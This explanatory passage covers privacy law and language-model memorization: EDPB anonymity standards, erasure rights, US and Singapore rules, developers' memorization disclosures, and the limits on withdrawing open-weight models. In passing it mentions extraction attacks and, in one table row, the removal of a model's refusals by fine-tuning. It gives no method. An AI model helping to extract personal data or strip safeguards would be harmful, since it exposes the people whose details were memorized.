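As the last row shows, developers have a strong reason to claim their models are anonymous, because unlawful data collection would then not affect the lawfulness of the finished model. But the EDPB requires the developer to prove anonymity. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it can treat the missing proof as a breach in itself.

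Companies that use someone else's open-weight model should check where its training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation. But a small firm that downloads DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has no way to find out how DeepSeek collected the data.

### Can people have their data corrected or erased?

The GDPR gives people the right to see their data and to have it corrected or erased. People can also object to the use of their data if the developer relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis. They must give reasons related to their own situation, and the developer can refuse if it has compelling grounds that outweigh their interests.

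These rights work best before training, when the developer can remove a page from the data. Afterwards, the developer can be certain the data is gone only by retraining the model without that page. Correcting an error is even harder than removing data, because a model has no single entry to change, as a customer file does, and may produce a wrong birth date by combining several texts.

A developer who receives a complaint will probably add an output filter. King and Saade note that this requires the developer to keep the information it is trying to suppress. To block Jane Doe's address, for example, the developer needs a list that contains her address. It must also protect that list, since a leak would expose, in one place, the details that people most wanted to hide.

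### The United States and Singapore

The United States has no general federal privacy law, only statutes that cover particular industries and relationships. The health privacy law HIPAA applies to hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It generally doesn't cover a developer who scrapes a forum where someone has posted a stolen patient file. ICLE also argues that none of the main statutes treats a model's parameters as a record of personal data.

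The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead their customers. It has required some of them to delete the data and the models they built with it. King and Saade consider this remedy unlikely for scraped public text, but possible if a chatbot company trains on users' conversations after promising not to.

Singapore's privacy regulator issued guidelines on generative AI on July 20, 2026. They are advisory, but they interpret binding law. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia (2026), developers can collect publicly available personal data without consent. If the data is behind a paywall, a login or a system that blocks automated programs, they must consider what the barrier is for, what it would take to get past it, and whether the same data is freely available elsewhere. A developer that still treats doubtful cases as public must put its reasoning in writing.

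This approach is simpler than Europe's but gives less weight to how the information became public. If a private message leaks and other sites copy it, the fact that it is freely available elsewhere counts in favour of collecting it. Under the EDPB's approach, a developer would also have to consider whether the people in the message could have expected it to be used this way.

Singapore is stricter about reusing customers' data. A company that needs consent must state explicitly that it will use the data to develop AI. A general notice about "new product development" is not enough, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

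| | European Union | United States (federal) | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on public web text | Needs a legal basis, usually legitimate interest | No general restriction | No consent needed if the data is publicly available |
| Training on customers' data | Needs a legal basis; customers can object if it is legitimate interest | Companies must not mislead customers | Consent requires a notice that mentions AI |
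| Requests after training | Rights to correction and erasure, though how far they reach into the model is disputed | No general right | Assessed individually; companies should remove the data before future training runs |

Singapore's regulator also expects companies to follow progress in removing inaccurate data from models, and lets them use output filters in the meantime. The regulator thus accepts that a company often can't correct the current model. But this approach helps only if the company still controls that model.

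### What do developers disclose about memorization?

The EDPB lists documents that regulators should ideally find when a developer claims that its model is anonymous. They cover the sources of the training data, the measures taken to reduce identification, and the methods and results of tests against extraction and membership inference. They also cover the ratio of training data to parameters, which is useful but does not show how often any one person's details occur in the data.

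Some developers publish the results of memorization tests. Google detected no memorization in VaultGemma. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 gives lower memorization rates than for earlier models, and Google found no personal data in the memorized outputs it checked. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 gives rates of about 1% to 4% for its largest model, depending on the test. ICLE points out that such figures measure how often the model continued a test prompt with the original text, not how much of the corpus it has memorized.

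Other developers have published much less. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, describe the training data in general terms. OpenAI also says it filters the data to reduce personal information. Neither document gives figures for how often the model reproduces its training text, so outsiders can't tell how well any filtering worked.

Even a perfect result on a random sample leaves much uncertainty. If a test of *n* random passages finds no memorization, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Google tested about a million passages from VaultGemma's 13-trillion-token corpus. Divided into 50-token passages, that corpus would allow for up to:

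3 ÷ 1,000,000 × 13 trillion ÷ 50 ≈ 780,000 memorized passages

A test that can't rule out 780,000 memorized passages is weak evidence that the risk is insignificant for every person, though the real number could be far lower and most of the passages might contain nothing personal. Similarly, Google reported low average memorization for Gemini 2.5, yet outsiders recovered more than three quarters of a *Harry Potter* book from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

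A more useful test would look for the people at greatest risk. The developer could repeatedly prompt the model for the private phone numbers and addresses that appear most often in its corpus, and for similar ones that don't appear there. Outsiders rarely have the corpus, so usually only the developer can do this properly.

Disclosure laws have not yet produced this kind of evidence. California now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but King and Saade find that the law, AB 2013, has no specific enforcement provisions and has led to short, vague reports. Even a detailed description of the sources would not show what the model memorized, and a company deciding whether to use a model needs to know both.

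### What can a developer undo after release?

A developer that offers a model only through an interface can respond to problems it did not foresee. If it publishes the parameters, most of those responses reach only people who choose to download a new version.

| Later problem | Model behind an interface | Published parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The model recites someone's address | Block the address for all users | Publish a corrected version; old copies still contain it |
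| Researchers find a new extraction method | Restrict the prompts or settings it relies on | Anyone with a copy can use the method |
| A regulator orders the model's deletion | Withdraw it and delete the company's copies | Delete the company's copies; others remain |
| Someone removes the model's refusals by fine-tuning | Limit or monitor fine-tuning | No technical way to prevent it |

A licence could require users to delete old versions, but the developer wouldn't know who had kept one. Others may also have fine-tuned the model and published the results under new names, so even a cooperative user might not realise that a product contains the withdrawn model.

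The EDPB wants regulators who assess whether a model is anonymous to consider both the technology available when someone uses the model and how that technology may develop. It also warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. A model that seems anonymous on its release date may therefore stop being anonymous when someone invents a better attack. The developer can reassess and withdraw a model kept behind an interface, but if thousands of people have downloaded it, each copy could now contain personal data, and some of the copies' owners will never hear about the change.

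If a developer offers a model only through an interface, rather than releasing its weights, it can usually stop further disclosures to ordinary users. But it can't take back what users have already saved, and a thief who steals the parameters has the same access as someone who downloads an open-weight model.

A developer could offer a model through an interface for several months before publishing its parameters. During that time it could fix leaks that users report, and retrain the model if the leaks were serious. This would catch personal details that come up in ordinary use, but could miss text that only someone with the parameters can recover. The developer would have to look for that text itself, or give outside researchers supervised access to the parameters before publishing them.

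Publishing parameters also has privacy benefits. People can run an open-weight model on their own computers, so they don't have to send a medical question to a company that may keep it for years or train on it. Independent researchers can measure memorization far more accurately when they have the parameters, as they did with Llama. These benefits mainly help the model's users and improve future models, while the people whose details the model has memorized bear the risk. Few of those people know that they are in the training data, and none can withdraw the published copies of the model.
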